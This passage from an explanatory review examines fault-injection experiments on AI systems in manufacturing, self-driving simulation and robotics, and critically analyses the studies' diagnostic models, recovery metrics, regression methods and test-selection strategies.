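| Disrupted links | Started many simultaneous uploads and downloads, as in a flooding attack | 0 of 5 nodes | 1 or 2 nodes |

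Noise has two levels and the other six factors have three each, so the full design has 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 scenarios. Only one has every factor at its normal level. The researchers ran five tasks per scenario, at most two of them under fault conditions, for a total of 7,290 tasks. At six minutes each, the tasks take 729 hours of computing, or about five days if six computers share the work equally.

The noise row in the table above follows the later reanalysis by Wang, Jin and Kang, which lists the normal level of the signal-to-noise ratio as "high" and the fault level as "low". Zeng and colleagues label them the other way round, which makes less sense because a low ratio means a lot of noise.

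Some of the levels are also an odd match for a real factory. Four of the ten inputs are the invented series, so if the researchers chose the failed inputs at random, 40% of single-sensor failures hit an input that hardly matters. The average harm from a failed sensor will then look smaller than it would on a printer whose sensors are all useful.

Class imbalance is an even stranger hazard. In the normal condition, 40% of the circuits in a batch are defective, and at the hazard's most severe level only 10% are, which most factories would prefer. The imbalance can still cause problems for the model, but some of them come from how the researchers measure performance.

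### What the F1 score measures

Zeng and colleagues use the F1 score twice, to measure how well the pipelines label circuits and to measure how well the diagnostic model finds faults. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

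Here TP is the number of real cases flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of real cases missed. A model that never raises an alarm has an F1 of 0, even if faults are so rare that its answer is nearly always right. The researchers therefore preferred F1 to accuracy for diagnosis.

Suppose a pipeline catches 90% of defective circuits and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. In a batch of 100 circuits with 40 defective, it catches 36, misses 4 and raises 6 false alarms, so F1 = 72/82 = 0.88. In a batch of 100 with 10 defective, it catches 9, misses 1 and raises 9 false alarms, so F1 = 18/28 = 0.64. The pipeline's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both batches, but its score in the second is below 0.75, the failure threshold in the recovery demonstrations.

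The example treats defective circuits as the positive class. If conforming circuits are the positive class instead, F1 rises slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. In both cases F1 changes with the mix of circuits, so a lower F1 under class imbalance is weak evidence of a problem with the model.

### How the diagnostic model works

The diagnostic model receives performance and runtime data for each completed task. The performance data are the accuracy, precision and F1 of the three pipelines. The runtime data are six series recorded while the computer worked: processor use, processor temperature, memory use, download bandwidth, upload bandwidth and the volume of data sent. Tasks vary in duration, so the runtime series vary in length.

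The model first compresses each kind of data with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode its input as a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. It encodes the performance data as 16 numbers. For the runtime data, it uses an autoencoder with memory of earlier time steps, which produces 16 numbers for each step.

A long task therefore still has more numbers than a short one. To fix this, the model passes the numbers for each moment through a small network φ, adds up the results and passes the sum through another network ρ:

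f(S) = ρ( Σ φ(z) ), summed over all moments z in the task S

The output has 16 numbers, however many moments there are. Joining these to the 16 numbers from the performance data gives a 32-number summary, Z.

The model then has to decide which faults are present, and different faults leave different traces. An overloaded processor may show up in the temperature, a dead sensor only in the accuracy. The model therefore has a separate "attention head" for each fault j, which reweights the summary:

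Z ⊙ softmax(WʲZ + bʲ)

Training sets the values of Wʲ and bʲ. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add to 1, and ⊙ multiplies each of the 32 numbers by its weight. With two numbers and scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so this head would rely mostly on the first number. Two further layers use the reweighted summary to predict whether fault j is present. Because the model makes a separate prediction for each fault, it can report several at once.

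All the parts train together to minimize the autoencoders' loss plus 0.1 times the classification loss, so the summary has to preserve the data and help identify faults.

One of these inputs, the performance data, would be hard to get in a factory. Accuracy, precision and F1 all require the correct labels, which a plant doesn't have until it measures the finished circuits. A plant that tests every circuit could run the same diagnosis after a delay, but one that relies on the AI system instead of testing would have no performance data to give the model.

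### How well it found the faults

Zeng and colleagues compared their model with three others. One is the same model with a single attention head shared by all faults. The other two are XGBoost and random forest, another method that combines decision trees. The tree methods can't take series of varying length, so the researchers gave them summary statistics such as the length, standard deviation and entropy of each series. They also trained a separate tree model for each fault and added synthetic examples of the rarer cases, a technique known as SMOTE. These are the average F1 scores from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set:

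| Fault | Proposed model | Single head | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensors | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Distribution shift | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Class imbalance | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Singular pipelines | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The researchers report that their model performs best on four of the five faults, which is true if ties count. It leads alone on failed sensors and noise, ties with the single-head version on distribution shift and with random forest on singular pipelines, and scores slightly below random forest on class imbalance. Its lead over XGBoost on noise is 0.02, equal to the standard deviation of its own score across folds.

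The comparison with the single-head version is the most informative, because the two models receive the same data and differ only in the number of heads. Separate heads add 0.23 on class imbalance and 0.19 on singular pipelines, but nothing on distribution shift. The comparison with the tree methods is harder to interpret because they also differ in algorithm, form of input and use of synthetic examples, so a poor score for random forest might reflect badly chosen summary statistics.

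Zeng and colleagues write in their discussion that distribution shift and class imbalance are relatively easy to diagnose, citing the high scores of the tree methods. But the tree methods scored high on class imbalance and singular pipelines, and only 0.78 and 0.70 on distribution shift.

The two easy faults may be easy for mundane reasons. Class imbalance shifts the performance scores arithmetically, as in the example above. A singular pipeline takes twice as long to compute because the researchers built that delay into the fault model, and the tree methods receive the length of the series as one of their statistics. A singular pipeline in a real plant might not slow down, and the score of 0.95 might then be out of reach.

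The table leaves out failed nodes and disrupted links. Both are detectable from a missing result, so the models only had to distinguish one from the other. Random forest did so with F1 scores of 0.92 for nodes and 0.91 for links, and XGBoost with 0.90 and 0.89. Zeng and colleagues write that the inputs were the performance data, which cannot be right if the task produced none. They presumably mean the runtime data.

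The model also detects sensor failure but not its severity. It does not distinguish one failed sensor from two, which the researchers leave for later work. An operator's decision whether to stop the line may depend on how many sensors have failed.

The study also does not report how much each fault, or each combination of faults, lowered the pipelines' performance. Estimating those effects is the main strength of a full factorial design, but Zeng and colleagues used their 1,458 scenarios as training data for a classifier. The classifier's scores show only which faults are easy to recognize.

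### Four measures of recovery

The researchers define four metrics for repair, which follows diagnosis. A failure begins at time t₁, when performance P falls below the minimum satisfactory level. Mitigation starts at t₂, and performance returns to the minimum level at t₃.

| Metric | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Failure duration | t₃ − t₁ | Lower |
| Recovery efficiency | (t₃ − t₂)/(t₃ − t₁) | Higher |
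| Performance retention | Average of P from t₁ to t₃ | Higher |
| Restoration rate | Total P over a period Δt after t₃, divided by total P over a period Δt before t₁ | Higher |

Three of these are reasonable, although the printed formula for the restoration rate reverses the limits of one integral and would give a negative number as written. Recovery efficiency is problematic.

Suppose two failures each go undetected for 100 seconds, and one then takes 100 seconds to repair while the other takes 900. The quick repair has a recovery efficiency of 100/200 = 0.5 and the slow one has 900/1,000 = 0.9, so the slow repair scores much better on this metric.

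The example reflects a general property of the metric. If detection takes d seconds and repair takes r seconds, the metric equals r/(d + r), which increases with r for any fixed d above zero. Earlier detection also raises the score. For a 100-second repair, cutting the detection delay from 100 seconds to 25 raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. The metric therefore measures how small the detection delay is compared with the repair time. That is worth knowing, but "recovery efficiency" is the wrong name for it, because a team could raise its score by repairing faults more slowly.

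Other fields have simpler measures. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro services, describes recovery time, which runs from the lowest point of performance to its restoration, and recovery rate, the slope of the performance curve. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) also measures recovery speed by the slope. If both repairs in the example raise F1 steadily from 0.60 to 0.75, the quick one gains 0.0015 per second and the slow one about 0.00017, so the quick repair correctly scores higher.

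### Two recoveries

Zeng and colleagues demonstrate two repairs. In one, the diagnostic model detects a data fault on printer 1, and the system substitutes fault-free data from printer 5, whose labelling model is the most similar. In the other, it detects singular pipelines and substitutes printer 3's pipelines. The researchers set the minimum F1 at 0.75 and Δt at 400 seconds, and they track the best of the three pipelines on each task.

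| Repair | Failure duration | Performance retention | Restoration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute data | 664.58 s | 0.598 | 0.822 |
| Substitute pipelines | 711.39 s | 0.759 | 0.897 |

They give no value for recovery efficiency. The system records performance only when a task ends, so failure and the start of mitigation fall at the same moment (t₁ = t₂). The formula would then give a perfect score of 1 however long the repair took. Omitting the value was sensible, but the study therefore never tried the metric on real data, which might have revealed the problem with slow repairs.

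The retention of 0.759 in the second row is inconsistent with its definition. Retention is the average performance during a failure, and a failure is a period when performance is below the minimum of 0.75, so retention must also be below 0.75. The researchers may have used a different minimum for this demonstration or included some time when performance was acceptable.

Given the restoration rates, F1 averaged at most 0.822 after the data substitution, since it was at most 1 before the failure. The system returned to an acceptable level and not much higher. But the 400-second window is barely longer than one average task, so this figure is based on one or two batches.

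Zeng and colleagues infer from the lower retention and restoration that the data fault was more severe than the pipeline fault. They compare only one trace of each fault, although the testbed could have supplied hundreds of traces. The failure durations differ by 47 seconds, but the system updates its performance record only about every six minutes. According to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on how researchers measure resilience, a single performance curve describes the outcome of one event, and several curves better show a system's general capacity to cope.

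Repeated traces without the repair would also have helped. Most tasks in the experiment ran without faults, so the next batch on the same node might well have scored better anyway.

Substituting printer 5's readings for printer 1's can bring the F1 score back up, because it gives the pipelines clean data to work on. But those readings describe circuits that printer 5 made, so they can't reveal whether a particular circuit from printer 1 is defective, and printer 1's circuits go unchecked until someone fixes its sensors.

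The pipeline substitution raises the same doubt, to a lesser degree. Even at the most severe level, one of the three original pipelines still works, and the researchers plot whichever pipeline did best. They can identify it because they have the correct labels, but an operator without them would have to guess.

For failed nodes and links, the planned repair is to move the task to another computer. The researchers describe this but don't demonstrate it.

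### Extreme results and robust regression

In a second study, Wang, Jin and Kang, one of whom also worked on the original experiment, used the testbed data to estimate how much each fault affects performance. They tried to predict F1 and computing time from the faults present in each task. They were concerned that faults produce extreme results, which can badly distort an ordinary regression.

Ordinary regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. A task 4 standard deviations from the line adds as much to that sum as 16 tasks 1 standard deviation away, so a few extreme results will pull the line away from many ordinary ones.

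Wang, Jin and Kang use a different criterion, the density power divergence. As *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (2019) sets out, it weights each observation by its probability density under the fitted model, raised to a power α. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a result at distance r from the line has a weight proportional to

exp(−αr²/(2σ²))

With α = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary least squares. With α = 0.5, a result 1 standard deviation from the line has a weight of 0.78, and one 4 standard deviations away has a weight of 0.018. The distant result then has less than a tenth as much influence on the line as the near one, whereas in ordinary regression it would have four times as much. The exact choice of α made little difference in the researchers' experiments.

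They combine this with the Lasso, which penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets unimportant ones to zero, and call the result DPD-Lasso. They present it as new, but *Robust adaptive variable selection in ultra-high dimensional linear regression models* (2020) had already combined the same criterion with an adaptive form of the Lasso. The newer part is a faster algorithm for the calculation.

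Wang, Jin and Kang first tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 observations and 50 predictors, 25 of which had a real effect. They corrupted 0%, 5% or 10% of the observations by shifting both predictors and outcomes by 20 units, and repeated each test 100 times. With corruption, the ordinary Lasso performed much worse, while DPD-Lasso and an existing robust method called SparseLTS remained stable, with DPD-Lasso performing slightly better. On clean data, all three methods predicted about equally well, but DPD-Lasso made substantially more mistakes about which predictors mattered, a weakness in a tool meant to identify which faults matter.

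The artificial corruption also differs from anything likely to happen in the testbed. The predictors there are the fault settings, which the experimenters chose, so nobody will record one that is off by 20. F1 can't be off by more than 1. Computing time is the outcome most likely to contain extreme values.

The researchers fitted each model to a random 70% of the testbed observations, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. DPD-Lasso had clearly smaller prediction errors than the ordinary Lasso and SparseLTS for both outcomes.

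This result is puzzling because the researchers scored predictions by squared error, which the ordinary Lasso is designed to minimize. With 10,430 training observations and only 20 predictors, the Lasso should come very close to the best score any linear model can achieve on a random test set. If another linear model clearly beats it, the likely reason is a difference in how the researchers tuned the methods or treated the test data, and the size of the advantage depends on that difference.

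A robust method may be unsuitable here because it discounts extreme values, which in a fault-injection experiment may be the finding rather than mistakes such as misplaced decimal points. In the invented factory, a failed sensor and a processor fault together gave an accuracy of 0.70, although adding their separate losses predicted 0.88. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this result is 3.6 standard deviations from the prediction, and with α = 0.5 its weight would be about 4%. When such combinations are rare in the data, a robust regression without interactions can fit the ordinary tasks very well while giving almost no weight to the severe failures.

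The reanalysis seems to have been vulnerable to this problem. Separate columns for every level of the five faults, the five machines and the three pipelines per machine would alone require 23 predictors, so a model with 20 has no room for interactions. Wang, Jin and Kang also compare prediction errors without listing each fault's estimated effect, which leaves unanswered the most basic question about the experiment, how much harm each fault does.

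### Observations that do not match

The two papers' accounts of the data also conflict. Wang, Jin and Kang report 14,901 observations, about twice the 7,290 tasks in the original experiment, even though they removed some. Each observation may be the result of one pipeline, with three for each of 4,967 remaining tasks, which would fit the total well (3 × 4,967 = 14,901). If so, the three observations for a task share a batch, a computer and any fault, and a random split will often put some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. Prediction errors on new tasks could then be larger than the reported ones.

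They also attribute the 1,458 scenarios to five factors, though it takes all seven to reach that number. They describe the five machines as fog nodes, while Zeng and colleagues describe them as printers. This second discrepancy affects the analysis of computing time, because a cloud server and a Raspberry Pi may take very different times to do the same task. If the machine variable records the printer, the model doesn't account for which computer did the work, and some of the "extreme" times may just come from tasks that ran on a different kind of computer.

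They removed the tasks with failed nodes or disrupted links, faults that stopped the system completely at either level. Of the 1,458 scenarios, 1,296 include at least one of these faults, which leaves 162 combinations of the other five factors.

The lower fault level disables one fog node out of five. Four nodes and the cloud server remain available, and Zeng and colleagues propose sending the task to one of them as a repair. A complete stop therefore suggests that the testbed did not reassign tasks when these data were collected. With reassignment, a disabled node might delay the task by a few minutes, or it might overload the remaining computers. The data can't show which would happen, because a task that never finishes has no F1 score to analyse.

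## Simulation experiments with faulty sensing and perception

In the manufacturing testbed, a wrong label had no effect on the next circuit, but when a driving system misjudges a distance, the car moves differently and its cameras then record a different scene. A closed-loop test reproduces this dependence by letting the system's outputs change a physical or simulated world, which changes the system's next inputs. Engineers usually run such tests in simulation, because disabling a real car's sensors in traffic is dangerous and nobody could recreate the exact situation afterwards.

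### One run, step by step

A simulator tracks the position and speed of every object. In each cycle it calculates what the vehicle's sensors would register, and the injector alters some of that data according to the fault model. The AI system interprets the altered data and issues commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The simulator then moves the vehicle and everything around it, and the next cycle starts from the new positions. At the end, engineers record whether the vehicle collided, how close it came to other objects and whether it reached its destination.

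In a deterministic simulator, a run with an injected fault stays identical to the reference run until the fault changes a command. After that, the vehicle's position and sensor readings differ between the runs, so engineers generally compare outcomes rather than individual camera images.

Many perception errors cause no collision because the vehicle has time to recover. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If it fails to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead for one second, it covers 15 of those metres and still stops with about 6 metres to spare. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the same error leaves only 15 metres for braking, and the car hits them at about 24 km/h.

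Much smaller errors can be dangerous when the car is near a decision threshold. A car that needs 4.0 seconds to cross a junction should reject a gap of 3.9 seconds. If its data are 0.3 seconds old, the approaching vehicle appears 0.3 seconds further away, so the car estimates the gap at 4.2 seconds and pulls out.

### Fault models for sensors and perception

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) gives equations for eight common sensor faults. In the table, h(t) is the correct reading at time t. The last three rows are errors in what a perception system reports about the objects around it.

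| Fault | Reading or report that the system receives | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | A constant b | Frozen sensor |
| Offset | h(t) + b | Poor calibration |
| Gain | g × h(t) | Wrong scaling |
| Drift | h(t) + d(t), where d changes slowly | Heat or ageing |
| Noise | h(t) + n(t), where n is random | Interference |
| Spike | h(t) + s(t), where s is brief and large | Electrical disturbance |
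| Delay | h(t − τ) | Overloaded processor |
| Packet loss | h(t) with probability p, otherwise zero or nothing | Bad connection |
| Misalignment | Object positions rotated by a fixed angle | Knocked camera |
| Missed object | A real object is absent | Poor light, weak training data |
| Invented object | A nonexistent object is present | Reflections, misclassification |

The equations don't specify the size, start or duration of each fault, and these can matter as much as its type. If a camera points 5° to one side, an object 10 metres away appears 0.9 metres from its true position. An object 50 metres away appears off by 4.4 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

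### Faults in the readings

The most direct method is to alter sensor readings before the AI model receives them. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network that estimates the charge remaining in an electric car's battery. The network bases each estimate on 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases leads to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

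The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. The researchers fixed a single bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with those from undamaged data. They tested bits 3 to 64 of the voltage, current and temperature readings, for a total of 372 combinations (62 bits × 3 inputs × 2 values). Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current and then temperature faults. However, fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, so the size of an error in the data was a poor predictor of its effect on the estimate.

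The effect also changed as the battery ran down, because of the way computers store numbers. The software scales all readings to between 0 and 1. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets a number's size in powers of two. Bits 3 to 10 were already 1 for every reading in this experiment, so fixing them at 1 changed nothing. Fixing bit 12 at 1 turns a reading of 0.8 into 1.6, while fixing bit 11 at 1 leaves 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. A voltage input with bit 11 stuck at 1 therefore did no harm until the charge fell below about 44%, and engineers who injected this fault only when the battery was well charged would have classified it as harmless.

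A simple check that every input lies between 0 and 1 would catch both errors. Skoglund and colleagues propose a monitor for the estimator but did not test it. They also used recorded data, so a wrong estimate never changed how the car used or charged its battery. The network's training data came only from discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while a battery is charging. The experiment shows how wrong the estimates can be, but finding out whether a battery would overheat requires a closed-loop test with a simulated charger.

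Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report closed-loop results for lost camera images. They use a hardware-in-the-loop rig, in which real computing hardware runs against a simulated environment. A workstation simulates the road and sends camera images ten times a second to a small computer of the kind that robots and vehicles carry. That computer runs the driving software and returns the commands. The injector delays some images, and the software discards any that arrive too late. These are the percentages of successful runs for a system with separate perception, planning and control:

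| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

At a loss of 10%, each camera loses one image a second on average. The car could still follow another vehicle in most runs, but nearly half of its attempts to overtake failed. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 240 runs. If that was the sample size, the standard error of the lowest figure is about 3 points, far too small to explain the difference between manoeuvres. Testing only vehicle following would have made this system appear tolerant of lost images.

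### Errors injected after perception

Engineers can simulate perception errors by altering the list of objects that the perception system passes to the planner. Altering camera images instead requires a realistic simulation of the camera, and engineers can't be sure which error the AI model will make as a result. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) calls errors in the object list hallucinations and injects six types into simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. The car has to find a gap between five vehicles that approach from the left at up to 54 km/h and have right of way.

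The six error types have 20 settings in total, such as the angle of a misalignment or the vehicle that disappears. The researchers tested each setting at five probabilities from 1% to 50%, with both intermittent and permanent errors, which gave 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. The analysis covers 9,661 of these runs and 8,695 reference runs. All runs included ordinary sensor noise, so the reference runs also varied.

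The published coefficients imply that about 1.3% of reference runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.9% of runs in the injection conditions. The next table compares the odds of a collision with those in the reference runs. Because collisions were rare, these odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities.

| Injected error | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
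| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Misalignment | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Invented vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

This ranking depends heavily on the settings. All the blind regions were on the left, where the traffic came from, but only half of the misalignments were in the dangerous direction. Leftward rotations had no significant effect, while a rightward rotation of 25° raised the odds sevenfold. The four rightward rotations have an average odds ratio of about 4.5, close to that of the blind regions. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. When the researchers hid or invented the third vehicle in the line, collisions became less common than in the reference runs.

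The figure for permanent errors understates their danger. The simulator decides once, at the start of each of these runs, whether the error will occur. The five probabilities average 18.2%, so about 82% of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. The odds of a collision in the whole group were still 3.86 times those in the reference runs. If the runs without an error were as safe as the reference runs, roughly one in five of the runs with an error must have ended in a collision.

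The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other measure, the minimum distance between the car and the nearest vehicle. This averaged 8.62 metres in the reference runs and 1.73 metres less in the group with permanent errors. If only the 18.2% of runs with an error were responsible, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, more than the original 8.62. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. Perhaps the injection code slowed the control loop, which ran on a laptop.

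There is now little support for Nascimento and colleagues' argument, based on the distance measure, that wrong distances reduce the safety margin even where they don't clearly increase the number of collisions. Their collision results are better supported. The odds of a collision were no higher than in the reference runs at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, then rose steadily to 8.5 times the reference level at 50%.

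A car can also fail by waiting at the junction forever, and falsely detecting other vehicles might well cause this. The simulation allowed for this outcome, but the study does not report how often it happened, and an overcautious car looks safe if only collisions are counted.

Injecting errors after perception also leaves out their causes. The study can compare missing a vehicle with detecting it late, but it can't show which sensor faults cause the system to miss vehicles or how often they do so. Injecting errors at this point also bypasses anything inside the perception system that might correct them, such as a comparison between two sensors.

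In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) injected faults even later, by replacing the driving system's commands. They recorded the commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had detected nothing. They wanted to test a separate safety layer that detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and can override the AI system.

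The researchers compared the AI system alone, an older safety layer called Perception Simplex, and their own new safety layer. They ran each one ten times in each of two situations, for a total of 60 runs. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the car collided in every run with the AI system alone and stopped in every run with either safety layer.

In the second situation, the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The older safety layer often braked to a halt anyway and completed only one route in ten. The newer layer uses the AI system's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle is in the way, and it completed seven in ten. The unprotected AI system completed every route and took about 10.5 seconds, compared with about 15 for the protected cars that finished.

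Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, because a system that collided in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of producing this result. Bansal and colleagues rely mainly on a mathematical proof that the new layer keeps the guarantees of the old one, but the proof covers only missed obstacles. They also assume in their tests that the sensors work, lane detection is correct and obstacles stand still.

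Replayed commands don't respond to events in the simulation, so the AI system is effectively outside the loop. A real system might have noticed the obstacle late and braked, or swerved at the same moment as the safety layer intervened. Because the test starts from the commands, it also can't include faults that affect both the AI system and the safety layer, such as dirt on the lidar sensor they share, which could blind both at once.

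### Completing a task safely

For robots that handle objects, a safety violation is harder to define than a collision, and a robot may complete its task despite one. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such violations in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system. Two AI models controlled a simulated two-armed robot in six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other and opening a microwave door. Both models use camera images and joint positions, and one, RDT, also takes a written instruction.

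The researchers defined eight kinds of fault. Two change the instruction by deleting the target object or swapping the roles of two objects. The others hide an object from the camera, move it, change its friction, override the gripper, delay one arm or mistime the release of a block during a handover. Some faults apply only to certain tasks or to the model that takes instructions, which leaves 74 combinations of task, model and fault.

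For each run, Tian and colleagues separately check whether the fault took effect, whether the robot met the situation the fault was meant to create, whether it broke a safety rule and whether it completed the task. The second check matters because a mistimed release has no consequence if the robot never reaches the handover. In their first experiment, all 1,600 injected faults took effect, but only 1,230 created the intended situation. The robots broke a safety rule in 699 runs. In another 370, they broke no rule but failed the task.

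Deleting the target from the instruction and swapping the roles each led to 67 violations in 200 runs, and changing the friction and delaying an arm each led to 68. It would be surprising if four such different faults did equal harm. If the runs covered the six tasks evenly, each task had about 33 runs, and two tasks that always ended in a violation, whatever the fault, would account for about 67 violations. In that case, the robots might have broken the same rules without any fault.

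Tian and colleagues report no violations in 600 fault-free runs, but under their definition a violation counts only if the robot was exposed to an injected fault, so the number had to be zero. Applying the same safety rules to an undisturbed robot would give a more informative reference.

A second experiment compared several ways of choosing tests, and 281 of its runs completed the task despite a violation. In one run, the instruction "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container too far from the plate, which counted as a violation, and the task later registered as complete. An engineer who looked only at task success would have passed this run. However, the violation appears at position 1 in the execution log, possibly before the robot had moved the container, so the starting arrangement alone may have triggered the rule.

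### Searching for dangerous faults

Many of the faults tested by random injection have no effect. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, an automated alternative. It uses a safety margin, the distance a car can safely travel minus the distance it needs to stop. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another, predicts how a particular fault at a particular moment would change this margin. DriveFI selects the faults predicted to reduce the margin to zero or below.

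In tests on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. This is a very large gain, even if some of the 561 are versions of one weakness, such as the same fault at neighbouring moments. However, the method can miss faults whose effects the network predicts badly.

Reinforcement learning needs no such prediction. A program injects a fault, receives a reward based on how badly the run went, and learns over many runs which faults bring the highest reward. In *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-based Fault Injection* (2020), Moradi, Oakes and colleagues tried this on a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Their program found its first critical fault sooner than random injection did and achieved better fault coverage. The faults such a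 program finds depend on how the reward is defined. A reward given only for collisions does not train it to look for faults that make a car stop in the middle of a motorway.

Abboush and colleagues describe a third method, DELFASE, which uses generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that train against each other) to identify critical faults. DELFASE covered more of the possible faults than random sampling but could choose only from a predefined set.

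Researchers have mostly used language models to write tests. Abboush and colleagues gave five models written safety requirements for cars and asked which sensors a test should disturb. On the 97 requirements that concerned sensors, the best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 97.5% against the expected answers. The researchers did not measure whether the model's tests expose more failures than tests chosen by engineers or at random, and engineers still had to decide when each fault should start.

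The language model in FaultGene takes an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and writes a complete scenario as a program. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 corrected examples and tested it on 200 new combinations. For the driving system with separate modules, 89% of the programs compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55% without the training. The generated tests also reproduced the main pattern in the rig's earlier results, in which lost images affected overtaking most. With 10% of images lost, overtaking succeeded in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the hand-made ones.

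Yuan and Kurdahi report that FaultGene prepares tests 72 times faster than manual work, based on estimates of ten minutes and 12 hours per type of fault. The tests still take just as long to run, so a campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs would take 203 hours instead of 440, which is 2.16 times faster. The estimate also leaves out the reference tests that the researchers had to make by hand to train the model.

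EAST fixes its whole list of tests in advance, without using earlier results, and tries to cover every combination of task, model and fault. Tian and colleagues compared it with random selection from the valid tests and with a fixed rule that always takes the first suitable fault. Each method had 600 attempts over five repetitions.

| Result | EAST | Random choice | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
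| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Combinations tried per repetition, of 74 | 74 | 59–63 | 12 |
| Combinations with a valid test per repetition | 63 | 53–59 | 12 |
| Runs with a safety violation | 182 | 197 | 248 |
| Distinct patterns of failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |

The fixed rule produced the most violations, but it did so by repeating the same 12 combinations, so a raw count of failures is a poor measure of a search. EAST covered the most combinations, but random choice found 12 more patterns of failure. An engineer who must show that every type of fault was tested has good reason to use EAST, while one who wants to see as many different failures as possible might do better with random choice. With any of these methods, the share of runs that fail is not a failure rate for normal operation, because the tester decides how often each fault occurs.

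### Repeatability and realism

Failures in simulation are easy to study because engineers can usually repeat them. Tian and colleagues replayed all 1,600 fault runs from their first experiment with the same settings and random seeds, and every replay matched the original. They also selected eight runs from the later comparison and replayed each ten times, using a new random seed for the AI model each time. All 80 replays matched. A replay counted as a match if it showed the same safety-relevant behaviour, even if the robot's exact movements differed. The 80 replays are good evidence that those eight results were not flukes, but they provide little evidence about other runs.

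Hardware-in-the-loop tests have realistic timing but are less repeatable, because a real computer may take slightly longer on the same task from one run to the next. Timing can also affect tests that run entirely in software. Nascimento and colleagues defined their delays as 20 or 40 cycles of the control loop, and a cycle took 14.5 milliseconds on average. On a computer twice as fast, the 40-cycle delay that tripled the odds of a collision would last only 0.29 seconds, and a delay of that length had no clear effect in their experiment. Setting the delay in seconds would avoid this problem in a repeat of the study.

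Adding real hardware to a simulation doesn't make the simulated world more realistic, because the camera images still come from a graphics program. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated results with real ones. They simulated a self-driving car's encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated selected cases with the real car on a test track. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the repeated cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. Safe results therefore carried over more reliably than unsafe ones in this small set of tests, but none of the tests included an injected fault.

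In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella disturbed the camera images when they compared a small physical car with its digital twin. Although the twin was a faithful copy, only some results carried over from it to the car.

None of the hallucination, Simplex, FaultGene and EAST experiments used a physical vehicle or robot. Their results probably apply best to real systems when the outcome depends on simple motion, such as whether a car that brakes a second late can still stop, and are less certain when it depends on details that simulators reproduce poorly. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that contact forces, sensing and controller timing may differ on a real robot. These differences matter most for faults such as altered friction, which affect the robot only through contact.

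## Experiments with faults in processors and model computation

The simulation experiments changed what an AI model receives or reports. Faults can also start in the processor that runs the model, for example when a neutron strikes a memory cell or a worn transistor sticks. The inputs are then correct and the model is the one engineers tested, but some step of the calculation goes wrong.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

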